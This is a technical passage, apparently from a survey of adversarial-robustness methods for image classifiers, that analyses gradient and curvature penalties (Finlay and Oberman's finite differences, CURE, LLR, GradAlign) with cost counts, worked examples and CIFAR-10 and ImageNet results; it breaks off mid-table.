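Finlay and Oberman regard the approximation error as useful. The error in D is at most ω(h)/h, where ω is the tangent error that must be small for robustness, so they argue that minimising the penalty also indirectly reduces ω(h). They make the same argument in terms of curvature in their 2019 poster.

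This argument is only partly convincing. Since D ≈ ‖g‖ + ½h dᵀHd, the penalty discourages a loss that bends upwards along d. But ω covers every direction and every input, while D samples only one direction at each training image. If the loss bends downwards, D can be small even where the gradient is steep. For example, with a slope of 6, a curvature of −1,200 and h = 0.01, the estimate of D is 6 − 6 = 0. At an image where the gradient is zero, d is also zero, so the penalty doesn't depend on the curvature there.

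In practice the trained networks were much closer to linear. For perturbations of Euclidean length up to 0.5, the estimate of ω fell from 1.80 in the undefended CIFAR-10 network to 0.02 with the finite-difference penalty at λ = 1. Adversarial training at 8/255 also gave 0.02. The exact L2 penalty at the same λ lowered the estimate only to 1.31.

That exact penalty had very little effect. Clean error was 4.35%, almost the same as without a defence, and the average gradient norm fell only from 3.05 to 2.75, compared with 0.35 under the finite-difference penalty. A stronger exact penalty might also have made the loss more linear, so the comparison doesn't isolate the error term's contribution.

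The networks also used ReLU units, for which double backpropagation ignores any change in which units are active. A finite step can capture these changes. If a unit is off at x but on at x + hd, its weights and bias affect the second loss value and receive a gradient from the penalty. This could be an advantage of the finite difference, since Rodríguez-Muñoz and colleagues found that the exact penalty depends heavily on smooth activation functions.

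### Two robustness bounds

Finlay and Oberman also use gradients to estimate how far an image is from the nearest adversarial example. The estimate is based on a different loss, ℓ(x), which is the highest output for a wrong class minus the output for the correct class. This loss is negative when the classifier is right, and an attack succeeds once it raises the loss to zero.

Their simpler bound uses the Lipschitz constant K, the fastest rate at which ℓ can change anywhere. An attack must raise the loss from ℓ(x) to zero, so the perturbation must have a size of at least

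−ℓ(x) / K

The other bound uses the gradient at the image itself. No perturbation of size up to ε can succeed if

[−ℓ(x) − ω(ε)] / ‖∇ℓ(x)‖ ≥ ε

where the norm is again the dual norm.

Suppose ℓ(x) = −0.6. For the CIFAR-10 network with the L2 penalty at λ = 1, the largest gradient norm in the paper's statistics is 1.33, so the Lipschitz bound gives a distance of about 0.45. At a distance of 1, ω is 0.05. If the image has the average gradient norm of 0.35, the left side of the local bound is (0.6 − 0.05)/0.35 = 1.57. This exceeds 1, so the local bound rules out any attack up to a distance of 1. In the undefended network, ω is 1.80 at a distance of 0.5, which exceeds 0.6, so the local bound can't guarantee anything at that distance, however small the gradient.

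Both bounds are valid, but nobody can compute K or ω exactly for a large network. Finlay and Oberman estimate them by fitting an extreme value distribution to the largest values from many batches. The resulting distances are therefore heuristic, and the paper's own attacks contradict some of them. For the exact L-infinity penalty at λ = 0.1, the local bound implied that at most 25.69% of the images were vulnerable at 2/255, but the attacks succeeded on 41.63%. Finlay and Oberman acknowledge that the bound fails on some images because ω is hard to estimate.

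They also used randomised smoothing, which classifies many noisy copies of an image and takes the most common answer. Its guarantees are rigorous but apply only to the smoothed classifier, not to the underlying network. At a Euclidean distance of 0.5, 63% of CIFAR-10 images had no guarantee of correct classification when the network was trained with their penalty, compared with 92% for the undefended network. Networks that other researchers had trained for smoothing did better, with 57% and 43%.

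### Training time

Finlay and Oberman report that finite differences were roughly 10% faster than double backpropagation on networks sized for MNIST and 50% faster on CIFAR-10 networks. For the L-infinity penalty at λ = 1, CIFAR-10 training on one GPU took 5.15 hours with finite differences and 9.89 hours with double backpropagation. Ordinary training took 2.06 hours, and seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 took 12.10 hours.

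The finite-difference penalty needs more multiplications than the exact penalty, so its saving comes from elsewhere. By Etmann's count, a network with L layers needs L operations for each of the two forward passes, L for the input gradient and L − 1 for each of the two backward passes that update the weights. The total is 5L − 2, or 248 for 50 layers, compared with 199 for the exact penalty and 99 for ordinary training.

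Training with finite differences took 2.5 times as long as ordinary training, as these counts predict. Double backpropagation took 4.8 times as long, far above the predicted factor of two. Ross and Doshi-Velez had measured a factor only slightly above two for the exact penalty. The difference may be partly due to Finlay and Oberman's network, a ResNeXt, which splits its convolutions into groups. The software may have handled the second derivatives of grouped convolutions inefficiently.

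When the penalty is on the parameter gradient, finite differences do take fewer operations than double backpropagation. For a network with L layers, Karakida and colleagues count about 6L matrix multiplications with finite differences and 9L with double backpropagation, including those that form the weight gradients. In their measurements, residual networks trained more than twice as fast with finite differences.

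Finlay and Oberman's penalty has no clear memory advantage over double backpropagation. If a program keeps the activations for both x and x + hd until the weight update, it stores two arrays per layer, as double backpropagation does in a plain ReLU network. The program can use less memory by processing the two inputs one after the other, but it must then repeat a forward pass. The penalty has a much clearer advantage in software support, because fused attention and PyTorch's compiler both work with a first-order training step.

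On ImageNet, training with λ = 1 took 33.87 hours on four GPUs, compared with 20.30 hours without a defence. Finlay and Oberman describe this as 50% more time, but their table shows an increase of 67%. With λ = 0.1, the increase was 61%.

### Robustness on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The table compares the CIFAR-10 networks under L-infinity attacks. Shafahi and colleagues proposed "free" adversarial training in 2019 as a faster variant of adversarial training. It repeats each batch several times and uses each backward pass to update both the weights and the perturbation.

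| Training | Clean error | Error at 2/255 | Error at 8/255 | Hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undefended | 4.36% | 70.82% | 98.94% | 2.06 |
| Finite-difference penalty, λ = 1, h = 0.1 | 9.02% | 18.47% | 58.69% | 5.15 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 2/255 | 6.17% | 16.80% | 53.90% | 10.82 |
| Seven-step adversarial training at 8/255 | 16.33% | 22.86% | 46.02% | 12.10 |
| Free adversarial training, 2 repeats | 6.82% | 22.61% | 63.95% | 1.91 |
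| Free adversarial training, 8 repeats | 19.94% | 34.09% | 61.48% | 2.04 |

Finlay and Oberman say that adversarial training was about 5% more robust than their best models. Against attacks of size 8/255, that is true only of the network trained on weaker 2/255 attacks. The network trained on 8/255 attacks had an error of 46.02%, almost 13 points lower than the 58.69% for the network trained with the penalty, although its error on clean images was higher.

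Adversarial training at 2/255 beat the penalty on clean images and at both attack sizes, so the penalty's only advantage in that comparison is that it takes half the time. Free adversarial training with two repeats weakens even that advantage, because it took less time than ordinary training. It also had a lower clean error than the penalty, and its error under attack was only about 4 to 5 points higher. The penalty is a reasonable compromise between these methods, but it isn't as robust as multi-step adversarial training.

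The results look better for Euclidean attacks. With the L2 penalty at λ = 1, the average distance to the closest adversarial example rose from 0.12 to 0.81, compared with 0.74 for adversarial training at 8/255. But the penalized network's clean error was 20.31%, and the adversarial training used L-infinity attacks. With the penalty at λ = 0.1, the average distance was 0.63 and clean error was 8.03%. Adversarial training at 2/255 did better on both, with an average distance of 0.66 and clean error of 6.17%.

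Finlay and Oberman trained the ImageNet networks with only the L2 penalty and measured top-5 error, which counts a prediction as wrong if the correct class is not among the five most likely. With λ = 1, the error on clean images rose from 6.94% to 10.26%. Under attack at 2/255, it fell from 90.21% to 52.79%, but at 8/255 it was still 95.93%, compared with 98.94% for the undefended network. The method is fast enough to train on ImageNet, but it provides almost no protection at 8/255. Finlay and Oberman did not compare it with an adversarially trained network, because the standard multi-step training on ImageNet needed more computation than they had.

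### Tests for gradient masking

To check for gradient masking, Finlay and Oberman used the Carlini-Wagner, Boundary and LogBarrier attacks as well as PGD. The Boundary attack uses only the classifier's decisions, not its gradients. The LogBarrier attack, which Finlay had developed with colleagues, doesn't depend on the slope close to the original image. They ran all four attacks on 1,000 random images from each dataset and kept the smallest successful perturbation for each image.

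PGD found the closest adversarial example for most images, as we would expect if the gradients are informative. But another attack did better on a significant share of the images, so using PGD alone would have overstated the robustness. Taking the best of four attacks was careful for 2019, and it makes severe gradient masking unlikely.

It is still a less demanding test than AutoAttack, which includes Square Attack, a stronger gradient-free method for L-infinity perturbations. The journal version appeared several months after AutoAttack but used the original four attacks. Finlay and Oberman's code page has scripts for downloading the trained networks, so evaluating them with AutoAttack wouldn't require new training.

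In a later independent study, *A Closer Look at Accuracy vs. Robustness*, Yang, Rashtchian and colleagues (2020) compared several training methods, including gradient regularisation. Adversarial training and two related methods, TRADES and robust self-training, produced the smoothest and most robust networks. TRADES penalises changes in the prediction under attack, and robust self-training adds unlabelled images.

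This ranking agrees with Finlay and Oberman's own results at 8/255, but it may understate how well their penalty can perform. In Yang and colleagues' implementation, *tulip.py*, the step size h defaults to 1. In Finlay and Oberman's experiments with the L-infinity penalty, increasing h from 0.1 to 1 raised the error at 8/255 from 58.69% to 83.86%. Yang and colleagues' code uses the L2 direction, for which the best h may be different, and the default can be changed for each experiment. A fair re-evaluation would need to tune h as well as λ.

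## Curvature penalties: CURE and its relatives

Finlay and Oberman hoped their finite step would discourage curvature as a side effect, but other defences penalise curvature directly. The best-known is CURE (curvature regularisation), which Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues proposed in *Robustness via curvature regularization, and vice versa* (2018). CURE also uses a finite difference, but between two gradients instead of two losses, so training still needs double backpropagation.

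### How curvature shortens the distance to a mistake

Suppose the loss at an image has to rise by c before the classifier makes a mistake. If the loss is locally quadratic, a perturbation of Euclidean length r raises it by at most ‖g‖r + ½νr². Here g is the input gradient and ν is the largest eigenvalue of the input Hessian H, which is the curvature in the direction where the loss bends upwards most. Setting this expression equal to c and solving for r gives the lower bound of Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues on the smallest harmful perturbation:

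r ≥ (‖g‖/ν) · (√(1 + 2νc/‖g‖²) − 1)

As ν approaches zero, the bound approaches c/‖g‖, the distance that the tangent predicts. The table shows some values for c = 1.

| Gradient norm | Curvature ν | Lower bound on the distance |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | 4 | 0.50 |
| 0.1 | 0 | 10 |
| 0.1 | 4 | 0.68 |
| 0 | 4 | 0.71 |

With a gradient norm of 1, raising the curvature from 0 to 4 halves the bound from 1 to 0.5. A step of 0.5 then raises the loss by 0.5 through the gradient and another 0.5 through the curvature. Reducing the gradient norm to 0.1 raises the bound from 1 to 10 if the curvature is 0, but only from 0.5 to 0.68 if the curvature is 4. Once curvature dominates, a gradient penalty alone can raise the bound very little.

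The lower bound is exact when the gradient points along the direction of greatest curvature. For CIFAR-10 images, the average cosine between the two directions was 0.43 in an ordinary network and 0.90 in one fine-tuned on attacked images, compared with about 0.02 for two random vectors. The paper also gives a corresponding upper bound, which depends on this cosine. With a gradient norm of 1, a curvature of 4 and a cosine of 0.43, the true distance is between 0.50 and 0.61.

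Real losses are only roughly quadratic. Mustafa, Vandermeulen and Kloft (2020), in *Input Hessian Regularization of Neural Networks*, prove a bound that doesn't assume a quadratic loss. It replaces the loss with the margin between two class scores, and the curvature at the image with the largest Hessian norm in a ball around it. With a margin of 1, a gradient norm of 1 and a Hessian norm of 4 throughout the ball, it also gives 0.5. The largest Hessian norm in a ball is hard to compute for a real network.

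### From the Hessian to CURE

Adversarial training makes the loss much less curved. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues fine-tuned a ResNet-18 on adversarial examples and found far smaller Hessian eigenvalues at 100 test images. When the loss is nearly linear, the first gradient already gives the worst perturbation, so extra attack steps add little. Before fine-tuning, the network classified 38.0% of images correctly under single-step FGSM with a perturbation size of 4/255, but only 0.2% under 20-step PGD. After fine-tuning, the figures were 61.0% and 56.9%.

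Low curvature could be a by-product of adversarial training rather than the reason it works. CURE made it possible to test this because it reduces curvature without training on attacked images.

It starts from the sum of the squared eigenvalues of H, which is the squared Frobenius norm ‖H‖_F². As with the Jacobian, random directions give this norm on average:

‖H‖_F² = E‖Hz‖²

where z has independent standard normal entries.

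The second step replaces the random directions with a single direction z that is likely to have high curvature. CURE sets z to the signs of the gradient, scaled to unit length, as Finlay and Oberman do for L-infinity attacks. Using the gradient itself gave almost identical results.

The last step replaces the Hessian-vector product with a finite difference, Hz ≈ [g(x + hz) − g(x)]/h. CURE moves the factor 1/h² into the penalty's weight λ, so the training loss is

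L(x) + λ‖g(x + hz) − g(x)‖²

The penalty is small if the input gradient hardly changes along the step. The penalty measures this change in only one direction per image, but the estimated Frobenius norm of the whole Hessian also fell during training.

The full penalty squares the eigenvalues, so it treats upward and downward curvature alike. Downward curvature makes the loss rise more slowly than its tangent, which is harmless for robustness, so penalizing it may be unnecessary.

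CURE's finite step, like Finlay and Oberman's, captures changes in which ReLU units are active. The exact Hessian of the class scores misses these changes because it is zero almost everywhere, which is partly why Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues chose a finite step.

The paper sets h to 1.5 for pixel values from 0 to 255, but this scale is worth checking before reproducing the method. On that scale, h moves each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image by only 0.027 units, compared with 8 units for the attack. If pixel values instead run from 0 to 1, the same h moves each one by about 6.9/255. The 0-to-1 scale seems more likely, since the method aims to measure curvature over a useful distance.

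### Why CURE still needs double backpropagation

An exact penalty on ‖Hz‖² would require the derivative of H with respect to the weights, which is a third derivative. According to Srinivas, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2022), in *Efficient Training of Low-Curvature Neural Networks*, this means chaining the network's whole computation at least three times. CURE's finite difference avoids both the Hessian matrix and the third derivatives. But the penalty still contains two input gradients, and training has to differentiate each of them with respect to the weights. If M is the mixed second derivative, the penalty's gradient is

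2[M(x + hz) − M(x)]ᵀ[g(x + hz) − g(x)]

with z detached, which loses nothing here because z depends only on signs.

In the tanh network from the earlier examples, the input gradient at x = 1 is 0.7269 and its derivative with respect to w₁ is 2.019. At x = 1.1, they are 0.7503 and 1.910. The penalty is the squared difference between the two gradients, 0.0234², or about 0.00055. Its derivative with respect to w₁ is 2 × 0.0234 × (1.910 − 2.019) = −0.0051. The values 2.019 and 1.910 are mixed second derivatives, which an ordinary backward pass through the loss can't compute.

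Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues count two backward passes for the penalty and about ten for a strong attack. The two passes each compute one of the input gradients, which is enough to find the penalty's value, but their count omits the passes that differentiate those gradients. By Etmann's count, a network with L layers needs 4L − 1 operations for double backpropagation at each of the two points, or 8L − 2 in total.

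| Training step | Operations for 50 layers |
|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 99 |
| Drucker and LeCun's penalty | 199 |
| CURE | 398 |
| Adversarial training, 3 steps | 399 |
| Adversarial training, 10 steps | 1,099 |

Measured times agree with this count. When Srinivas and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, an epoch took about 100 seconds with ordinary training, 270 with a gradient penalty, and 500 with either CURE or three-step adversarial training. CURE is therefore faster than ten-step adversarial training, but by a factor of less than three rather than five. It also uses a lot of memory, because the software has to keep the records of both gradient computations unless it recomputes them. It has the same problems with fused attention and PyTorch's compiler as the exact gradient penalty.

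CURE saves more time through its short schedule. It fine-tunes an ordinarily trained network for 20 epochs, raising h from 0 to 1.5 over the first five. Those 20 epochs take about as much arithmetic as 80 ordinary ones. The short schedule isn't unique to CURE, since the adversarial fine-tuning on CIFAR-10 also took 20 epochs.

### Robustness on CIFAR-10

The table gives accuracy under 20-step PGD at 8/255. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues took the figures for adversarial training from Mądry and colleagues.

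| Network | Training | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | Ordinary | 94.9% | 0.0% |
| ResNet-18 | CURE | 81.2% | 36.3% |
| ResNet-18 | Adversarial | 79.4% | 43.7% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Ordinary | 94.6% | 0.0% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | CURE | 83.1% | 41.4% |
| WideResNet-28×10 | Adversarial | 87.3% | 45.8% |

CURE raised accuracy under attack from zero to about 40% without training on any attacked images, which is strong evidence that curvature matters. Adversarial training was still 4 to 7 points better. On SVHN, a set of photographed house numbers, CURE reached 28.4% at a perturbation size of 12/255, compared with a published 33% for adversarial training.

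More PGD steps made little difference. The WideResNet's accuracy was 41.1% with both 40 and 100 steps. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried SPSA, an attack that estimates the gradient from loss values at random nearby points. If CURE had masked the gradients, SPSA should have done better than PGD. It did worse, leaving 44.5% of the images correctly classified.

CURE kept most of this robustness when it was later tested with AutoAttack. Croce and Hein measured robust accuracies of 38.50% for the WideResNet and 33.70% for the ResNet-18, 2.9 and 2.6 points below the published figures. The adversarially trained network of Mądry and colleagues fell 3.0 points to 44.04%. Several other defences in the same evaluation fell by more than 20 points, so CURE's small drop shows no sign of severe gradient masking.

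CURE can also do better than its original results. Qin and colleagues retrained it with a different learning-rate schedule and softplus, a smooth version of ReLU. Under their strongest attack, which targets every wrong class in turn, the retrained network had 45.43% accuracy, compared with 37.57% for a published CURE network. Adversarial training with the same recipe was still more accurate, at 48.79%.

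The penalty also works when added to adversarial training. *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training* (2020) reports that combining it with FGSM training prevented catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks, at perturbation sizes of 8/255 and 16/255.

### Searching for the direction of greatest curvature

CURE assumes that the sign of the gradient gives a direction of high curvature. Mustafa and colleagues instead search for the direction of highest curvature. Their penalty uses the operator norm of the Hessian H, which is the largest ‖Hv‖ over unit vectors v. For each wrong class, they subtract that class's score from the correct class's score and penalise the norms of the difference's gradient and Hessian.

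The search starts from a random v and takes ten gradient steps to increase ‖Hv‖, rescaling v to unit length after each one. Pearlmutter's method computes the Hessian-vector products exactly. Training then holds v constant and updates the weights to reduce ‖Hv‖. Danskin's theorem justifies this at the true maximum, where a small change in v has no first-order effect on the norm. Ten steps may not reach the maximum, and then the weight gradient is approximate.

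This method differentiates a Hessian-vector product with respect to the weights, which requires the third derivatives that CURE avoids. The computation still grows only in proportion to network size, but the constant is large. With ten classes, each image needs 90 search steps before the weight update, and with 1,000 classes it would need 9,990.

Mustafa and colleagues tested the method only on MNIST and Fashion-MNIST, a similar set of clothing images, and describe the results as preliminary. On Fashion-MNIST, adding the curvature term to the penalty improved robustness, but adversarial training did better for perturbations up to size 4. On MNIST, the curvature term helped only for perturbations larger than that. These datasets are too easy to show whether the extra derivatives are worthwhile on photographs.

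*SOAR* (2020) also uses Hessian-vector products, but it targets the attacker's best result under the full second-order approximation. For L-infinity attacks, it derives an upper bound on that result that includes an average over Hessian-vector products.

### Penalising the worst departure from linearity

A Hessian describes the loss at one point, while an attacker can use the whole region allowed by ε. The local linearity regulariser (LLR) of Qin and colleagues therefore looks for the perturbation at which the tangent is most wrong:

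γ(ε, x) = max |L(x + δ) − L(x) − g · δ|

where δ may change each coordinate by up to ε. No allowed perturbation can change the loss by more than |g · δ| + γ. The method accordingly penalises two quantities, γ and the size of g · δ at the perturbation it finds.

Like a PGD attack, the search starts from a random δ and takes a few steps, here to increase the gap between the loss and its tangent. The gradient of that gap with respect to δ is g(x + δ) − g(x), up to sign, so ordinary backward passes are enough. The weight update requires double backpropagation at x because both penalties contain g · δ, whose derivative with respect to the weights is Mᵀδ when δ is held constant. The loss at x + δ needs only an ordinary backward pass. LLR therefore uses double backpropagation at one point, and CURE uses it at two.

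On ImageNet, LLR needed only two search steps, while adversarial training used 30 attack steps. By Etmann's count, this should make LLR about six times as fast. Qin and colleagues measured training times of 7 hours for LLR and 36 for adversarial training on 128 processors. At 4/255, the ResNet-152 trained with LLR kept 47.0% accuracy under attack, compared with 39.7% for adversarial training. Its accuracy on clean images was also higher, at 72.7% compared with 69.2%. They used only 1,000 test images, but a 7-point difference is too large to be due to chance. At 16/255, LLR had no advantage under attack, and its clean accuracy fell to 51.2%.

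The saving is smaller for the CIFAR-10 networks, which needed 10 or 15 search steps. The best one reached 52.81% robust accuracy at 8/255, compared with 49.79% for adversarial training. Croce and Hein measured 52.84% for the same network with AutoAttack, which is unusually good evidence that the original evaluation was sound.

LLR works much better than adversarial training when the search is weak. With two steps on CIFAR-10, LLR had 44.5% accuracy under the strongest attack, even without the g · δ term, while adversarial training had 0%. LLR directly penalises the bumpy loss surface that lets a network defeat a weak attack. With only one step, though, LLR's accuracy fell to 1.6%.

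A nearly linear loss also tends to have a small gradient, at least with cross-entropy. Cross-entropy is itself a curved function of the class scores, so it can look linear only if the scores barely change. Qin and colleagues turn this into a bound:

|g · δ| ≤ √(2(γ + e)/p)

where p is the probability of the correct class and e is the error of a quadratic approximation. If p = 0.9, γ = 0.1 and e is negligible, the tangent can predict a change in loss of at most 0.47. Penalising γ alone should therefore suffice in principle. In practice, dropping the g · δ term reduced robust accuracy by 1.75 points on CIFAR-10 and 5.7 points on ImageNet.

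### Is it the curvature or the gradient?

Curvature and gradient size are hard to separate, because multiplying the loss by a constant scales both. Srinivas and colleagues therefore divide the Hessian norm by the gradient norm and call the result normalised curvature. They also designed a network that keeps this ratio low without computing any input derivatives.

Their method bounds the curvature of the whole network by the curvature and steepness of its layers. Each activation function is a shifted softplus,

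s(z) = (1/β) log((1 + exp(βz))/2)

which is close to a straight line for small β and to ReLU for large β. The network learns β, and a penalty keeps it small. Rescaled weight matrices and a modified form of batch normalisation limit the steepness of the other layers. The penalty depends only on a few learned parameters, so this is a first-order training step.

The table shows results for a ResNet-18 on CIFAR-100, a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. The attack is PGD with perturbations of Euclidean length 0.1.

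| Training | Gradient norm | Hessian norm | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 19.7 | 6,062 | 77.4% | 37.6% |
| Low-curvature network | 22.0 | 1,144 | 77.2% | 39.7% |
| Gradient penalty | 8.9 | 777 | 77.2% | 61.1% |
| CURE | 8.9 | 979 | 76.5% | 61.3% |
| Low-curvature network with gradient penalty | 9.9 | 154 | 77.3% | 63.4% |
| Adversarial training | 8.0 | 501 | 77.0% | 64.7% |

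Reducing the Hessian norm by a factor of five without reducing the gradient improved robustness by only 2 points. The plain gradient penalty matched CURE in about half the training time and produced a smaller Hessian norm. CURE's penalty also shrank the gradient, which could explain much of its benefit here.

The overlap arises because the input Hessian of the cross-entropy loss contains the term JᵀSJ, where J is the Jacobian of the class scores and S depends only on the predicted probabilities. A smaller Jacobian therefore also reduces curvature. In a ReLU network, this term is the whole Hessian at almost every input.

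The attack in this comparison is very small, though. A perturbation of Euclidean length 0.1, spread evenly over the image, changes each pixel value by about 0.5/255 (if values run from 0 to 1). The gradient's contribution to the loss grows in proportion to the perturbation's size and the curvature's grows with its square, so curvature matters less here than it would at 8/255. Even so, a fair test of any curvature penalty should include a gradient penalty as a baseline.

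### Distilled datasets and attribution maps

In *Towards Adversarially Robust Dataset Distillation by Curvature Regularization*, Xue, Li and colleagues (2024) compare CURE's penalty with a gradient penalty in dataset distillation, which compresses a large training set into a few synthetic images per class. They apply the penalty to the network that guides the synthesis, then train a new network on the synthetic images alone. With 50 images for each of ten ImageNet classes, CURE's penalty raised accuracy under AutoAttack at 1/255 from 12.9% to 42.5%. The gradient penalty reached 35.6% at its best setting.

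These figures call for caution because, with 100 images per class, the network trained with the curvature penalty had higher accuracy under AutoAttack (64.8%) than under 100-step PGD (57.5%), although AutoAttack should normally be the stronger test. Xue and colleagues state that the penalty needs only an extra forward pass, but it also needs a second input gradient and double backpropagation.

Curvature also affects explanations of a model's predictions. An attribution map shows which pixels influenced a prediction, and the simplest is the input gradient. The Hessian measures how quickly that gradient changes, so high curvature lets an attacker alter the explanation without changing the predicted class. Srinivas and colleagues show that, for small perturbations, the relative change in the gradient is at most about the perturbation's length times the normalised curvature.

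Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026), in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*, try to obtain low curvature without a penalty by training with a learning rate close to the largest that keeps training stable. Earlier work had linked large learning rates to low curvature with respect to the weights. Mehrpanah et al. prove that, under certain assumptions, this link extends to the input Hessian. One assumption, about how a ratio of layer quantities changes with the learning rate, may not hold for every network.

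They tested this on the same ten ImageNet classes by searching for small perturbations that turn the attribution map as far as possible. On their scale, a 35-degree turn scores about 0.6 and a 6-degree turn about 0.1.

| Training of a ResNet-50 | Accuracy | Attribution sensitivity |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 77% | 0.61 |
| Adversarial | 78% | 0.21 |
| "Explicit curvature" penalty | 84% | 0.11 |
| Large learning rate | 83% | 0.10 |

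The large learning rate gave nearly the same result as the explicit penalty, and the penalty made training about four times slower. However, that penalty is the squared length of an input gradient, so the experiment doesn't test CURE. Accuracy also rose by 6 points when only the learning rate changed, which suggests that the ordinary baseline was poorly tuned.

The benefit doesn't reliably extend to maps based on a transformer's attention weights. Mehrpanah and colleagues found that large learning rates concentrate attention on fewer patches, which can make those maps easier to manipulate.

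## Gradient alignment in single-step adversarial training

CURE's penalty contains input gradients, so training must differentiate them with respect to the weights. Adversarial training also computes input gradients, but it uses them only to choose a perturbed input and then trains on that input in the ordinary way, so it needs no second derivatives. The fastest version, FGSM training, takes a single attack step and sometimes fails without warning. GradAlign is an effective remedy that penalises changes in the input gradient's direction. This penalty requires double backpropagation, and researchers have since looked for replacements that need less computation.

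### Treating the perturbation as a constant

An adversarial training step finds a perturbation δ, detaches it and updates the weights with the parameter gradient at x + δ. But δ depends on the weights, so the full derivative of the loss with respect to a weight wₖ has two parts:

∂L(x + δ)/∂wₖ + g(x + δ) · ∂δ/∂wₖ

The first part holds δ fixed. The second, which detaching omits, is normally zero if δ is the worst allowed perturbation. Consider one coordinate of δ under an L-infinity limit. If it lies strictly between −ε and ε, the matching entry of the input gradient must be zero, because otherwise moving the coordinate would raise the loss. If it lies at a limit and its gradient entry isn't zero, raising the loss would mean crossing that limit, so a small change in the weights leaves the coordinate where it is. Either way, the coordinate adds nothing to the second part.

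This is an envelope argument, and Danskin's theorem gives its conditions. The set of allowed perturbations must be closed, bounded and independent of the weights. The gradient of the loss with respect to the weights must exist and be continuous in both δ and the weights. If these conditions hold and exactly one perturbation maximises the loss, the gradient with respect to the weights at that perturbation equals the gradient of the worst-case loss.

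If several perturbations tie for the worst, the worst-case loss has a kink, and a gradient step computed at only one of them can raise that loss. Suppose the derivative of the loss with respect to some weight is 1 at one worst perturbation and −2 at another. Training on the first lowers the weight, which raises the loss at the second.

Real training only approximately meets these conditions. ReLU networks aren't differentiable everywhere, and a few PGD steps may miss the worst perturbation. The update then reduces the loss at the perturbation the attack found, which may not reduce the worst-case loss.

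The FGSM perturbation depends only on the signs of g, and at almost every setting of the weights, a small enough change in the weights leaves those signs the same. The ordinary backward pass with the perturbation detached therefore gives the exact gradient of the FGSM loss. This holds even when the attack is poor and the FGSM loss is far below the worst-case loss.

### FGSM training as a gradient penalty

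To first order, as Simon-Gabriel and colleagues proved, an equal mix of clean and FGSM inputs adds an L1 gradient penalty with a weight of ε/2. Training on FGSM inputs alone doubles this to ε, and the weight update is

∇L(x + ε · sign(g)) ≈ ∇L(x) + εMᵀsign(g)

where ∇L is the parameter gradient and M the mixed second derivative. The right side is the exact gradient of L(x) + ε‖g‖₁, which the left side approximates without double backpropagation.

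In the tanh network from the earlier examples, FGSM with ε = 0.1 moves the input from 1 to 1.1, where the derivative of the loss with respect to w₁ is 1.651. The derivative of the penalised loss at the original input is almost the same, 1.4537 + 0.1 × 2.019 = 1.656.

This penalty uses an unsquared norm, unlike Drucker and LeCun's or Finlay and Oberman's. A squared L2 norm pushes a gradient entry toward zero less strongly as the entry shrinks, while the L1 norm pushes with the same strength until the entry reaches zero.

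All of this relies on the tangent estimate being accurate. If the loss curves sharply between x and the FGSM point, training can lower the loss at that point while the input gradient stays large.

### Catastrophic overfitting

In 2020, Wong, Rice and Kolter discovered that FGSM training can cause catastrophic overfitting, a sudden loss of robustness to multi-step attacks. In *Understanding and Improving Fast Adversarial Training*, Andriushchenko and Flammarion tracked this in a ResNet-18 trained on CIFAR-10 with a perturbation size of 8/255. Robustness collapsed around epoch 23, over about one epoch.

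| Measurement on test images | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy under FGSM | 43.5% | 86.7% |
| Accuracy under PGD | 40.1% | 0.0% |
| Gradient alignment | 0.95 | 0.05 |

Gradient alignment is the average cosine between the input gradient at x and the input gradient at a random point within ε of x in every coordinate. It is 1 if the loss is linear in that region and close to 0 if the two gradients are almost perpendicular. Before the collapse, the average PGD loss was never more than 5% above the FGSM loss, so one step was nearly as good an attack as many. Afterwards, FGSM pointed in the wrong direction and the network was training on harmless perturbations. It could withstand a full-sized FGSM step and still fail at a smaller step in the same direction. *Stable and Efficient Adversarial Training through Local Linearization* (Li and Yu, 2022) also shows this distortion in an FGSM-trained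 network.

Andriushchenko and Flammarion reproduced the collapse at 10/255 in a network with a single convolutional layer of four filters, so it doesn't require a deep network. One filter became an edge detector that strongly amplifies noise, so a little random noise switched on many of its ReLU units. When they set this filter to zero, alignment rose from 0.08 to 0.71. In deep networks, they couldn't find individual filters responsible for the collapse.

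Wong and colleagues' own remedy was to start FGSM from a random point and clip the result back to the allowed region. On CIFAR-10 this raised the largest workable ε from 6/255 to 9/255, but at 10/255 robust accuracy was again zero. Andriushchenko and Flammarion argue that the random start helps only because it makes the average perturbation shorter, and the tangent is more accurate over a shorter distance. At ε = 8/255, the recommended settings give perturbations about as long as plain FGSM steps of 7/255. Using such steps without any randomness gave 45.35% robust accuracy, compared with 45.60% for the random start and 36.35% for full FGSM steps. (All three runs stopped training before the collapse.)

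Most remedies try to keep the loss nearly linear around each image. *Revisiting and Exploring Efficient Fast Adversarial Training via LAW* (2023) divides them into better starting points for the attack and added penalties, and attributes the success of both to reduced non-linearity. But *Local Linearity and Double Descent in Catastrophic Overfitting* (2021) concludes from experiments on a simple network that high local linearity may be enough to prevent catastrophic overfitting but isn't necessary. Falling gradient alignment is therefore a good warning sign, but a remedy could work without keeping the loss nearly linear.

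### GradAlign

GradAlign adds the missing alignment to the training loss as a penalty:

Ω = 1 − cos(g(x), g(x + η))

where each coordinate of η is random between −ε and ε. The rest of the loss is the usual FGSM loss. Only the directions of the two gradients matter, so the network can't reduce the penalty just by shrinking them, as it can with CURE's.

To see why this needs double backpropagation, write u and v for the two gradients scaled to unit length and c for their cosine. The penalty's weight gradient is

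−M(x)ᵀ(v − cu)/‖g(x)‖ − M(x + η)ᵀ(u − cv)/‖g(x + η)‖

Both terms contain a mixed second derivative. Etmann counts 199 operations per step for FGSM training of a 50-layer network and 497 with GradAlign, 2.5 times as many. Andriushchenko and Flammarion measured a threefold slowdown.

The table shows their CIFAR-10 results under PGD with 50 steps and 10 random restarts, averaged over five training runs.

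| Training | Robust accuracy at 8/255 | Robust accuracy at 16/255 |
|---|---|---|
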